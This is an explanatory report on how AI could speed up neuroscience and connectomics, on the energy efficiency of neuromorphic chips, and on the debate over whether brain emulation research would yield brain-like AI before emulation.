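A wiring map doesn't show what the neurons do, so neuroscientists also record activity and train networks to predict it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one such network, a 2025 model of the mouse visual cortex by Wang and colleagues. Wang's team showed mice natural films and recorded about 67,000 neurons, for 900 minutes in all. One part of the network used the film and the position of the mouse's pupil to compute what reached the eye. Another processed the mouse's behaviour, such as its running speed. A shared core combined this information, and a final part used the result to predict each neuron's activity.

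Wang and colleagues tested the network on films it had not seen and measured the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. They adjusted this score for noise, because a real neuron responds somewhat differently each time a mouse sees the same film. A network whose core had learned from eight mice scored higher than networks trained on each mouse separately, which suggests that the core had learned something mouse brains have in common. The artificial neurons and the real neurons they imitated also responded most to lines at similar angles and places, although nobody had directly trained the network to match these responses.

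Such a model could reduce the number of experiments needed. A neuroscientist could show it thousands of films in an afternoon, find the few that should excite a certain neuron most, and show only those to a mouse. But because the model learned from neural activity rather than wiring, it can make good predictions without computing them the way the mouse does, which makes it a simulation rather than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms.

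ZAPBench, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark of 2025, could show how much a map of the brain's wiring helps in predicting its activity. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it responded to different scenes. Programs take a stretch of this activity and forecast what each neuron will do over the next half-minute or so. The team then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and Schons wrote in 2026 that the team expected to finish the connectome, or wiring map, that year. Researchers can then give a program the connectome as well as the recordings and see whether its forecasts improve. If they barely improve, a connectome will be less useful for modelling activity than its supporters hope.

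Language models can also predict the results of experiments. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues took 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each, changing the main result but keeping the text consistent. The task was to pick the real summary from a pair. A language model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. The models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. The experts with the most knowledge of a topic reached only 66%. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none.

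This result is striking, and language models have improved a great deal since then. But choosing between two finished summaries is easier than deciding which experiment to run. A model may also do well by recognising what neuroscientists usually find, which would make it least useful for the surprising results that change a field. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, not time saved, so we can't tell from their test how much faster neuroscience would go if laboratories followed a model's advice.

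### Why physical steps limit the gain

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a fraction p of the work runs s times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that 80% of a project is computer work, the rest is physical work, and AI makes the computer work ten times faster. A project that took 100 days would then take 28, with 20 days of physical work and 8 of computer work, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the computer work took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so AI could not make it more than five times faster without changing the physical work.

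The Wellcome report, for example, expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging with 20 electron microscopes. If the steps happened one after another and AI made everything except imaging ten times faster, the project would take 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 years, or 2.7 times less time. Even instant tracing and proofreading would make it only 3.4 times faster. These gains are much smaller than the 34-fold fall in cost for PATHFINDER in the table above, because proofreading makes up nearly all of the cost but a smaller part of the schedule.

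Buying more microscopes can shorten the imaging, since 40 would take about half as long as 20, but this soon becomes impractical for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would scan a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 machine-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 machine-years. Finishing in a decade would require about 19,000 microscopes at $0.5–10 million each, and only a handful of laboratories now have even a few. Expansion microscopy could lower the cost by using simpler machines, but someone would still have to cut, swell, stain and photograph the tissue.

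Recording from living animals is harder to speed up. Optical methods can follow about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, and they can't reach deeper than about 1.5 mm because tissue scatters light. An hour of behaviour takes an hour to record, however good the software is. Schons reports that the zebrafish team needed hundreds of attempts to get recordings and images from the same fish, and that the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

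Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Many steps can go only as fast as their chemistry allows, and laboratory skills take years to learn. This view is reasonable, but Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed list of steps, and AI could also let researchers skip some. For example, if a network trained on data from small animals could predict a neuron's activity from its shape and molecules, researchers might not have to record every neuron in a larger animal. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

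Researchers may also use the time AI saves to take on larger projects. Once a map takes less work, a laboratory may make ten to see how brains differ, instead of finishing one sooner. Neuroscience would then gain more than the formula suggests, though the first map would not arrive any earlier.

### Does the help go round in a loop?

If AI speeds up neuroscience and neuroscience speeds up AI, each gain could lead to another. A small loop of this kind already exists within connectomics. When proofreaders correct a brain map, their corrections become training data for better tracing software, which leaves fewer errors to correct in the next map. But better tracing software does little for language models or robots. Forecasters of AI therefore need to know whether what neuroscientists learn from their maps and recordings speeds up AI in general.

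A simple model shows how strong each link would have to be. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. Let a be the yearly growth of AI and n the yearly growth of neuroscience, on whatever scale we use to measure progress in each:

a = a₀ + b·n

n = n₀ + c·a

Here a₀ and n₀ are the growth rates that each field would have without the other, b is how much AI growth gains from each point of neuroscience growth, and c is how much neuroscience growth gains from each point of AI growth. Putting the second equation into the first gives

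a = (a₀ + b·n₀) / (1 − bc)

The top of the fraction is AI's own growth plus the direct help from neuroscience. The loop multiplies this by 1/(1 − bc). If a new chip adds one point to AI growth, neuroscience growth rises by c points, which adds bc points to AI growth. The next round adds (bc)², and so on. Including the original point, the total is 1/(1 − bc), as long as bc is less than 1. Pichler and colleagues' model of patents has the same structure, with citations setting the strength of the links.

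Suppose that c is 0.5, and that on their own AI would grow by 20% a year and neuroscience by 10%.

| | b = 0.05 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI growth without neuroscience | 20% | 20% |
| With direct help only | 20.5% | 25% |
| With the full loop | 21.0% | 33.3% |
| Multiplier from the loop | 1.03 | 1.33 |

A forecaster who ignored neuroscience would underestimate AI growth by one point with the weak link and by over 13 points with the strong link.

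The evidence suggests that b is much closer to 0.05 than to 0.5. AI took mostly loose ideas from the brain, engineers had their own reasons to adopt many of them, and recent progress has come more from scale and engineering. This history doesn't give an exact value for b, but if b were 0.5, recent advances in AI should depend on recent neuroscience far more visibly than they do.

There is better evidence that c is above zero, although 0.5 may be generous for neuroscience as a whole. AI has saved a great deal of work in connectomics, but that is a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping areas. Many other neuroscientists work with animals, patients and chemistry, where Amdahl's limit is stricter. A larger c would change little. With b at 0.05, the loop would multiply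 growth by only 1.05 even if every point of AI growth added a full point to neuroscience growth.

The model also leaves out the delay between a discovery in one field and its effect on the other. A discovery that takes 20 years to reach AI can't speed up AI in the next ten, even if b is large. Fast progress in both fields at the same time also isn't necessarily evidence of a loop, since the same pattern could come from cheaper computing, or from AI helping neuroscience without neuroscience helping AI.

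The value of b could rise. If a map of a mouse's cortex revealed a learning rule that let language models learn from far fewer examples, neuroscience would suddenly matter a great deal to AI. A forecaster can assign a small probability to a large jump in b, and assume for now that AI mainly helps neuroscience rather than the reverse.

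## Whether brain-inspired chips would speed up general AI

AI developers can borrow ideas from the brain for hardware as well as for algorithms. Some engineers hope that chips that work more like the brain would let developers do far more computing with the same electricity. DCD's *Creation of the electronic brain* credits the idea to Carver Mead, an engineer who saw that the physics inside a transistor resembles the way a neuron fires. Mead used that physics directly in analogue circuits and called the approach neuromorphic computing. Most large neuromorphic machines built since are digital, so they imitate how neurons communicate more than how neurons physically work.

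### How a neuromorphic chip differs from a graphics chip

A graphics chip keeps most of a network's weights in separate memory and moves them to its processors as needed. Thousands of processors then do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, synchronized by a clock that ticks more than a billion times a second. This works well if the chip can use each weight many times before fetching the next.

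A neuromorphic chip spreads its memory among many small cores, each storing the weights of its own neurons. A core sends a message only when one of its neurons spikes, so quiet parts of the network use little energy. There is usually no central clock, but the cores may still have to stay roughly in step. On Intel's Loihi 2 chip, 120 cores work independently within each time step and then wait for one another before the next begins, as described in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The analogue chip in BrainScaleS, a machine at Heidelberg University, has no time steps, according to Middlesex University's *Neuromorphic Hardware*. Envisioning's *Europe neuromorphic computing platforms* lists BrainScaleS as running 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than real neurons.

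### One spiking neuron

The usual artificial spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a voltage V that changes at each time step:

V(t) = λ·V(t−1) + the sum over all inputs i of w_i·s_i(t)

Here s_i(t) is 1 if input i spikes at that step and 0 if it doesn't, w_i is the input's weight, and λ is the share of the old voltage left after leakage. If V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops by θ.

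Suppose that λ is 0.5, θ is 1, and the neuron has two inputs, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.5.

| Step | Inputs that spike | Voltage left after the leak | Voltage with inputs added | Does it fire? | Voltage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | No | 0.6 |
| 2 | None | 0.3 | 0.3 | No | 0.3 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.15 | 1.25 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 4 | None | 0.125 | 0.125 | No | 0.125 |

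Because a spike is always 1, the neuron can add the synapse's weight when a spike arrives instead of multiplying the weight by an input. If no spike arrives, it does nothing for that synapse. The leak takes one multiplication per step, which adds little work for a neuron with thousands of synapses.

This model drastically simplifies a real neuron, yet it may be good enough to predict spikes. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019) describes contests in which researchers tried to predict when a real neuron would fire in response to an electric current. Simple models seem to have beaten complex ones, which have more parameters and so fit noise more easily. A model closely related to the one above did unusually well.

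### When spikes save energy

For each input, an ordinary artificial neuron does one multiply-add, meaning that it multiplies the input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. A spiking neuron does one addition for each spike it receives. Counting only this arithmetic, the spiking network uses less energy if

spikes per synapse × energy of an addition < energy of a multiply-add

Many papers assume 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an addition and 4.6 for a multiply-add. *Attacking the Spike* (2022), for example, uses these values for 32-bit numbers. They come from figures that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in 2014 for 45-nanometre chips, a technology that was already several years old. Dividing 4.6 by 0.9 gives a break-even point of about five spikes per synapse for each picture the network processes.

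One spiking network in *Attacking the Spike* needed 2.87 additions for every multiply-add in the ordinary version. The ordinary version would therefore use 1.8 times as much energy (4.6 / (2.87 × 0.9)). Another spiking network needed only 0.41 additions, so its ordinary version would use 12.6 times as much.

These ratios make spiking networks look better than they are, because ordinary networks can also skip computations. Many of the values passed between layers are zero, and a suitable chip can skip the multiplications that use them. If 80% are zero, an average input needs only 0.2 multiply-adds, and the break-even point falls from five spikes to about one.

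The ordinary network also doesn't need 32-bit numbers. A neuron that can spike at most once in each of five time steps has only six possible outputs, from no spikes to five. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares it with an ordinary neuron whose output is a 3-bit number, which has eight possible values. Multiplying by a 3-bit number takes much less energy than multiplying by a 32-bit one.

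### Why moving data can overturn the result

In Yan and colleagues' model, an addition takes about 0.054 picojoules on a newer chip, but sending one spike to the next core takes about 3 picojoules, a figure based on Intel's first Loihi chip. Sending a spike takes so much energy because it can come from any neuron at any time, so the chip has to send an address with it and find it a route. An ordinary network can send its values in a fixed order without addresses, using about 0.25 picojoules per bit.

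If a spiking network uses four time steps and each input spikes in 10% of them on average, each input sends 0.4 spikes. At 3 picojoules per spike, this takes 1.2 picojoules. The equivalent ordinary network sends 3 bits per input at 0.25 picojoules per bit, which takes 0.75 picojoules. The spiking network therefore uses more energy for sending, even though it sends fewer bits.

The energy used to fetch weights also affects the comparison. A spiking network fetches no weight for an input that doesn't spike, but may have to fetch the same weight several times if the input spikes repeatedly. When Yan and colleagues include all these uses of energy, they find that a network with five time steps saves energy only if its inputs spike in fewer than 5.7% of those steps. That is less than 0.3 spikes per input, compared with five in the simple calculation.

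They also ran image-recognition networks and put the measured spike rates into their model. With three time steps, the spiking network used 1% less energy than its ordinary equivalent on a ten-category image set and 26% more on a hundred-category set. With seven time steps, it used more than twice as much on both. Accuracy was nearly the same throughout. In some other settings, with short routes between cores and little reuse of weights, the spiking network used about half as much energy as the ordinary one.

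An ordinary chip can fetch a weight once and reuse it for many inputs. *Sustainable AI* (2025) argues that event-driven spiking networks can't do this because the spikes arrive in an unpredictable order. Yan and colleagues, however, point out that some designs hold spikes back and process several time steps together, which lets the chip reuse a weight but requires some extra memory.

Other calculations favour spiking networks. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) estimates that its spiking network uses slightly more energy than an ordinary one to move data but 12.5 times less for arithmetic, so it uses less energy overall. *Attacking the Spike* calls its own estimate pessimistic because it leaves out other ways in which neuromorphic chips save energy, including how they move data. The disagreement is largely about which ordinary network to use for comparison. A large saving in arithmetic can outweigh the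 energy used for extra data movement, but the saving shrinks if the ordinary network uses numbers with fewer bits and skips zeros.

Yan and colleagues make the fairer comparison, since developers already run many language models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. But they calculated their result from a formula rather than measuring it on a chip. The formula also counts the energy of sending a spike separately for each neuron that receives it, although a core could receive the spike once and pass it to many neurons. This may exaggerate how much energy spikes use.

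### Language models on neuromorphic hardware

Loihi 2 is the best-known neuromorphic chip. Intel's largest machine, Hala Point, has 1,152 of them and went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. Intel says it can hold 1.15 billion neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts.

Abreu and colleagues tried to run a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2. They chose a design that avoids large multiplications by giving nearly every weight the value −c, 0 or c. The chip can then add an input, subtract it or skip it. They compared it with two transformers, of 400 and 500 million parameters, running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots.

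| | Loihi 2 | Transformers on the Jetson |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when writing | 41.5 tokens per second | 13–15 tokens per second |
| Energy when writing | 0.41 joules per token | 0.7–1.2 joules per token |
| Energy when reading | 3.7 millijoules per token | 4.4–17.9 millijoules per token |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) These results are promising, but they are estimates from a preliminary version, and two of the four researchers worked at Intel, which makes the chip. The transformers used 16-bit numbers, and shorter numbers would probably have made them faster and cheaper to run.

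The Loihi 2 model was also much less accurate. It averaged about 40% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 51% for the larger of the two transformers. Guessing would score about 33%, so the Loihi 2 model beat chance by less than half as much as the transformer did. Abreu and colleagues think better training would close much of the gap, and a transformer with the same number of parameters and similar training scored only 41%.

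Abreu and colleagues also compared Loihi 2 with the H100, a graphics chip for data centres. When writing one text at a time, the same model used about 25 times more energy per token on the H100. But this test underuses the H100, which can work on many texts at once. When the model read a text of 16,000 tokens, which a chip can process in parallel, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token, a quarter of what Loihi 2 used. Loihi 2's advantage is therefore clearest in a device that serves one person, whereas AI companies do most of their computing in data centres.

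Each SpiNNaker2 chip, from the universities of Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small general-purpose processors, which programmers can use for spiking or ordinary networks. Some of the Dresden developers have run a small language model on it. The model matched the accuracy of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and SpiNNaker2 used less energy than a graphics chip working on one text at a time.

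IBM's NorthPole, which doesn't use spikes, has produced the most impressive figures. It keeps all its weights in memory beside its 256 cores. In 2024 IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole chips and reported that they were 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient graphics chip it tested and 73 times more energy-efficient than the fastest one. These are again the maker's own results, and because each figure uses a different graphics chip, they don't show how NorthPole compares with a single one on both measures. In 2025 IBM described a larger system of 288 NorthPole cards that ran three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 30 kilowatts.

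Placing memory beside computation also limits the size of the model, because such memory takes up a lot of space on a chip. NorthPole has 224 megabytes of this memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter requires 500 gigabytes. It would need more than 2,200 NorthPole chips, compared with seven graphics chips with 80 gigabytes each.

The largest spiking language models so far have run on graphics chips. In September 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They made the smaller one by converting an existing transformer and training it further, and reported that it kept roughly 90% of the original's performance. About 69% of its possible spikes did not occur. The team calculated that this would save a lot of energy, but a graphics chip can't take much advantage of missing spikes, and nobody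 had measured the savings on a neuromorphic chip. SpikingBrain also started answering much sooner after reading very long texts, but this was mainly because it used a form of attention that needs less computation.

### What happened to Eliasmith's forecast

Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist and philosopher at the University of Waterloo, is one of the strongest advocates of brain-inspired hardware. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), he predicted that machines would match human abilities within about fifty years. He expected neuromorphic projects to simulate billions of neurons in real time within three or four years, and the number to grow about tenfold every five years after that.

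The first part came true in theory. SpiNNaker, the Manchester machine that came before SpiNNaker2, reached a million processors in 2018. The number of neurons it can simulate is a maximum, calculated from the capacity of each processor. According to Middlesex University's lecture notes, each processor can simulate up to 2,048 neurons, so 768,000 processors could simulate about 1.6 billion. In 2018 researchers used SpiNNaker to simulate a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons, and it ran 20 times slower than real time. Getting it to run in real time took about another year of work on the software.

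Capacity has since grown more slowly than Eliasmith expected. If it had doubled every eighteen months, as he assumed, it would have risen from a billion neurons in 2018 to about 25 billion in 2025. Hala Point can hold 1.15 billion. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China announced in 2025, can hold about 2 billion, and the SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden is meant to simulate about 5 billion. At Eliasmith's rate, neuromorphic machines would have reached the size of a human brain before 2030, but they now look likely to take longer.

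Ordinary hardware did better than Eliasmith expected. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, although with simplified neurons. They say the main limits on simulations of mammal brains are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, no longer raw processing power. A neuromorphic design could ease these limits, so Eliasmith may still be right in the long run.

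However, the number of neurons is a poor measure of progress towards general AI. Eliasmith mentions that IBM had already simulated up to 500 billion neurons, several times as many as a human brain has, on conventional machines to test a chip design. The simulation didn't think like a person, because nobody knew how to connect and train the neurons to make it do so.

Hill similarly argues in *Future Games* (2015), a reply to Eliasmith, that even if artificial minds need both advanced technology and brain-inspired hardware, it doesn't follow that having both is enough to build one. She admits that Eliasmith was making predictions and didn't present them as a formal proof. Language models have since cast doubt on whether brain-inspired hardware is needed at all, because companies train and run them on graphics chips. Eliasmith's case is stronger for robots, which he mainly had in mind, because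 they have to carry their own power supply.

### How much time a more efficient chip could save

Eliasmith thought that conventional computers would eventually use too much power to simulate a brain at a reasonable cost. A similar argument now applies to AI in general. If developers can't get enough electricity for their data centres, a chip that does twice as much computing per joule lets them do twice as much in total.

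How much such a chip would speed up general AI depends on how fast computing power is growing without it. Suppose that the arrival of general AI depends only on the computing power available for training. If this grows fourfold each year, doubling it brings general AI forward by ln(2)/ln(4) years, or half a year. A tenfold gain would bring it forward by about 1.7 years. If a shortage of electricity had slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year, the same gains would bring it forward by about 1.7 and 5.7 years. So neuromorphic chips would matter most if electricity were the bottleneck.

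Brain-inspired chips would matter much less if developers could buy as much electricity as they wanted. Suppose a graphics chip costs $30,000 and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for five years. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $4,900. A chip with the same price and speed that used half the energy would reduce the total cost by only 7%.

Training is the largest obstacle. Backpropagation works only if a small change in a weight has some effect on the error. In a spiking network it usually has none, because it doesn't alter whether the neuron fires. Researchers work around this by training as if the neuron responded smoothly, or by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one. Both methods usually run on graphics chips. None of the language models above learned its weights on a neuromorphic chip.

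A chip that only runs trained models could still help if power is scarce, by freeing electricity for training. Suppose a company uses 60% of its electricity to run models and 40% to train them. If new chips halve the energy needed to run the models, the company can use 70% for training, 1.75 times as much as before. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate many answers, which such chips could do. But the company might instead use some of the saved electricity to sell more of its cheaper service, which would leave less for training.

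Software is another obstacle. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for Loihi 2's cores, approximate one function with a table of stored values, and add special neurons to sum a layer's activity. Programmers using graphics chips have nearly twenty years of tools, starting with CUDA. Researchers also tend to develop methods that run well on the hardware they have. Transformers spread partly because they suit graphics chips, so makers of neuromorphic chips must now either build chips that run transformers well or persuade developers to accept a different model design that may be less accurate.

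Graphics chips also keep improving, so a new type of chip that is twice as efficient today may have no advantage by the time its makers can mass-produce it and customers have rewritten their software. Chip makers can adopt the useful parts of neuromorphic designs without the rest. Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, sell AI chips that run ordinary neural networks and keep the weights in memory on the chip. Engineers had good reason to do this without studying the brain, since moving data uses so much energy.

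Placing memory beside computation therefore has a reasonable chance of making AI somewhat cheaper to run, but there is little evidence yet that computing with spikes would bring general AI sooner. The evidence would be stronger if an independent test showed a neuromorphic machine training a model with billions of parameters to the same accuracy as the latest graphics chips, with perhaps a tenth of the energy.

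## Whether brain emulation research would yield brain-like AI first

Supporters of whole brain emulation want to copy a particular person's brain into a computer. Critics argue that the research would reveal enough about brains for someone to build brain-like AI before the first copy works. Funding emulation would then mainly speed up the arrival of brain-like AI. This possibility is Bostrom's main example of technology coupling, and AI safety researchers have debated it for about fifteen years.

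### The argument in four premises

1. To emulate a brain, researchers must learn how its circuits compute.
2. They will learn this in parts.
3. Some of the parts will be enough to build capable AI before anyone completes an emulation.
4. AI developers will use those parts.

If all four premises are true, brain-like AI will arrive before emulation, even if none of the research's funders wanted that. The argument needs all four, so a reader who gives the first premise an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance given the earlier ones, should give the conclusion only about 41%.

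A partial brain emulation might model a mouse's cortex, or a human hippocampus on its own. The 2026 forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses the term broadly, to include a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the tools and knowledge that would let someone build one.

### Why people cared about the order

Many of those first interested in emulation feared that general AI would not share human values. An emulation of a kind person should start out with that person's values, and psychologists know a good deal about how people behave. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll of participants in a 2009 workshop. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to general AI.

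Emulations might also provide more time for safety work. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an arms race in which one side is four years ahead. If that side's emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures for the more powerful AI that would follow.

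According to the same talk, emulation needs computing hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could help it. But progress in any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI, and she left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

Later in 2011, a two-day workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, discussed this question. Participants gave the world only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, but they still advised against speeding up emulation research. Their deciding reason was that faster emulation research would, if anything, make superhuman AI arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. This was the best guess of a small group, who admitted that their method of collecting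 opinions had many shortcomings.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then gave the argument its best-known form, in which brain-like AI is the most dangerous of the three routes. Eth explains that brain-like AI would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to give chosen values, and would lack the compassion that an emulation copies from a person. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety falls as a design becomes more like a brain, then rises sharply as it approaches a complete copy.

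On this view, an emulation project that stops partway leaves the world near the bottom of the curve. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* places the bad region between 5% and 95% of the way to an emulation, and argues that a project is much more likely to end there than to succeed. Its author, who admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience, concludes that emulation research is harmful by default.

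### Can researchers copy a brain without understanding it?

The coupling would be much weaker if researchers could copy a brain the way a person copies a computer file without reading it. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan to combine brain scans with laboratory experiments relies on something like this. As Eth summarises it, each model of the neurons would guide the next experiments until the model was accurate enough.

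The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for optimism about brain emulation in *The Age of Em*. Brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a neuron that carry signals should be largely isolated from the cell's other processes. Engineers have already built useful artificial ears and eyes, which suggests that they can reproduce the signals and ignore the rest. If they can do this for each kind of brain cell, they can in principle do it for a whole brain.

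Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, quotes this argument and rejects it, though he would like it to be true. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works. He contrasts two kinds of program:

- The first is a vast list of neurons, each with its measured properties and connections. It behaves like the person, but nobody can read it, and most changes break it.
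- The second looks like an unusually complicated piece of AI software. It has readable learning algorithms, with labels such as "value function", and stores the person's memories and beliefs as long tables of numbers.

Someone with the second program could remove the tables, enlarge the cortex tenfold and replace the human drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. So although both programs are emulations, only the second is also a recipe for brain-like AI.

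Byrnes expects the first kind to fail because neurons do too many unexpected things. For example, when young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers knew what behaviour they wanted to explain, and the neurons were unusually easy to study, but building a working model took decades. The neurons turned out to release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and some of these chemicals spread without passing through synapses.

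Neurons are also hard to understand because their behaviour can depend on events from hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid it. Byrnes describes a study of the neurons that seem to be responsible, in which a new taste set off two chemical changes, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find the recordings baffling.

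Copying the brain seems easier than understanding it if the brain combines a few kinds of component into a great many circuits, because researchers then need to measure only the components. Byrnes suspects that there are roughly as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. He puts the number of circuits at no more than the low thousands, since only about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body. Nobody has counted the components, so this is a guess, but if he is right, the main reason to think copying would be a shortcut no longer holds.

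It is also hard to check and correct a model of a brain region without knowing what the region is for. If the model behaves differently from the real region, a researcher who knows the region's function can look for the missing piece, but one who doesn't has no idea how to fix it. Byrnes cites a circuit of about 30 neurons in the lobster's digestive system. Researchers know its wiring, but decades of work have not fully explained how it produces even its limited behaviour.

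Hanson and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Hanson argues that people will understand how individual brain cells process signals "within a millennium at the most". His claim is about what is possible, while the coupling argument is about what comes first. Copying the brain without understanding it could be possible but take much longer than copying it with that understanding. If so, researchers who wanted results sooner would choose to understand the brain, and the first premise would hold in practice.

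### Which parts would be enough?

Hardly anyone disputes that the knowledge will come in parts. A project could avoid this only if it spent years building a scanner without collecting any data, then scanned a whole human brain at once. A real project would test its methods on flies and mice first. Even a strict "copy only" project could copy a small piece of cortex before it could copy a whole brain, and people who left would take the methods with them.

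Secrecy might keep the parts from other developers, but it would require hiding the work of many people for many years, which *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers implausible. Byrnes also doubts that secrets would last. If emulations did come first, he expects that brain-like AI would follow within a couple of years at most.

The third premise is more doubtful, because a part of a brain may be useless without the rest. Byrnes makes the best case against the premise in the comments on the post. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is the part that matters for AI. A connectome of an adult brain mostly records what the algorithm has learned, like the trained weights of a neural network, and gives only indirect evidence of how it learns. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the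 mouse cortex, along with the cubic-millimetre map, so Byrnes expects a full connectome to add little to what they know about how the cortex learns.

This gives a possible answer to Salamon's question about which technology gains more. Suppose brain-like AI needs only the brain's learning rules, while emulation also needs a human connectome. Suppose also that researchers would normally find the rules in 20 years and finish the connectome in 35.

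| | Brain-like AI arrives | Emulation arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra funding | Year 20 | Year 35 | 15 years |
| Connectome 10 years sooner | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 years |
| Learning rules 10 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 35 | 25 years |

Funding work on the connectome narrows the gap between the arrival of brain-like AI and emulation, while funding the search for learning rules widens it. Whether emulation research favours brain-like AI therefore depends on the kind of research and on which prerequisite arrives last. In this example emulation never comes first, because it needs everything that brain-like AI needs and more. It may also need data that a connectome lacks, such as which genes are active in each cell.

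The post's author accepts part of this. The argument concerns projects that intend to finish an emulation, and a project that only maps wiring would not finish one. But the author suspects that publishing even a mouse connectome would make partial emulations much easier to build, and notes that human cortex may differ enough from mouse cortex to teach AI developers something new. Byrnes agrees that a project that went all the way to a human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities before it finished.

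Another commenter claims that an emulated mouse could never become a superhuman AI, however long it ran. The author replies that somebody else could enlarge the emulated cortex many times over and train the result. Language models have improved as they were enlarged, which lends this some support. But enlarging a mouse cortex would help only if the model could still learn, so this worry also depends on whether researchers have found the learning rules.

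A project could leave those rules out on purpose by emulating only the fast electrical signals and ignoring the slower changes in a neuron's shape, chemistry and gene activity. According to the post, such a copy might behave like the person for up to 30 seconds but would diverge within ten minutes, because it could not form new memories or ideas. It would give AI developers little, but would also be of little use as an emulation.

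No partial emulation has yet made a leading AI system more capable. The post's explanation is that neuroscience has not progressed far enough to offer much that AI could use. This could well be right, but it makes the third premise hard to test, since a sceptic would also expect no gains so far.

### What happens when machine learning fills the gaps

Brain emulation researchers will probably never have all the measurements they want. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way round this. In small animals such as worms and young zebrafish, researchers can map the wiring, label the molecules and record the neurons' activity. A model trained on these data could learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Researchers could then apply it to larger brains, where recording from every neuron is impossible. A 2021 study provides some support for this approach, showing that the size of a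 synapse in a mouse's cortex reliably predicts its strength.

A model built from trained pieces can still be an emulation at the level of neurons if each piece imitates one kind of neuron and researchers check it against recordings of that kind. If they instead adjust the unknown values until the whole model behaves correctly, the result may not be an emulation at that level, because many combinations of values can produce the same behaviour.

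For example, suppose a neuron's output is a weighted sum of two inputs, with true weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In all the recordings, both inputs are on, so the output is 1. Training could just as easily settle on weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which also add up to 1 and so match every recording. But if only the first input is on, the model gives 0.1, while the real neuron would give 0.7. A brain model might have billions of such weights.

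This model simulates the brain without emulating it. Because it is partly copied from a brain and partly produced by ordinary training, it is hard to distinguish from brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the model may drift away from human values in situations its training data didn't cover, which weakens the reason for wanting an emulation. It also argues that a laboratory that turns an incomplete brain model into a useful program by training it shows AI developers how to do the same.

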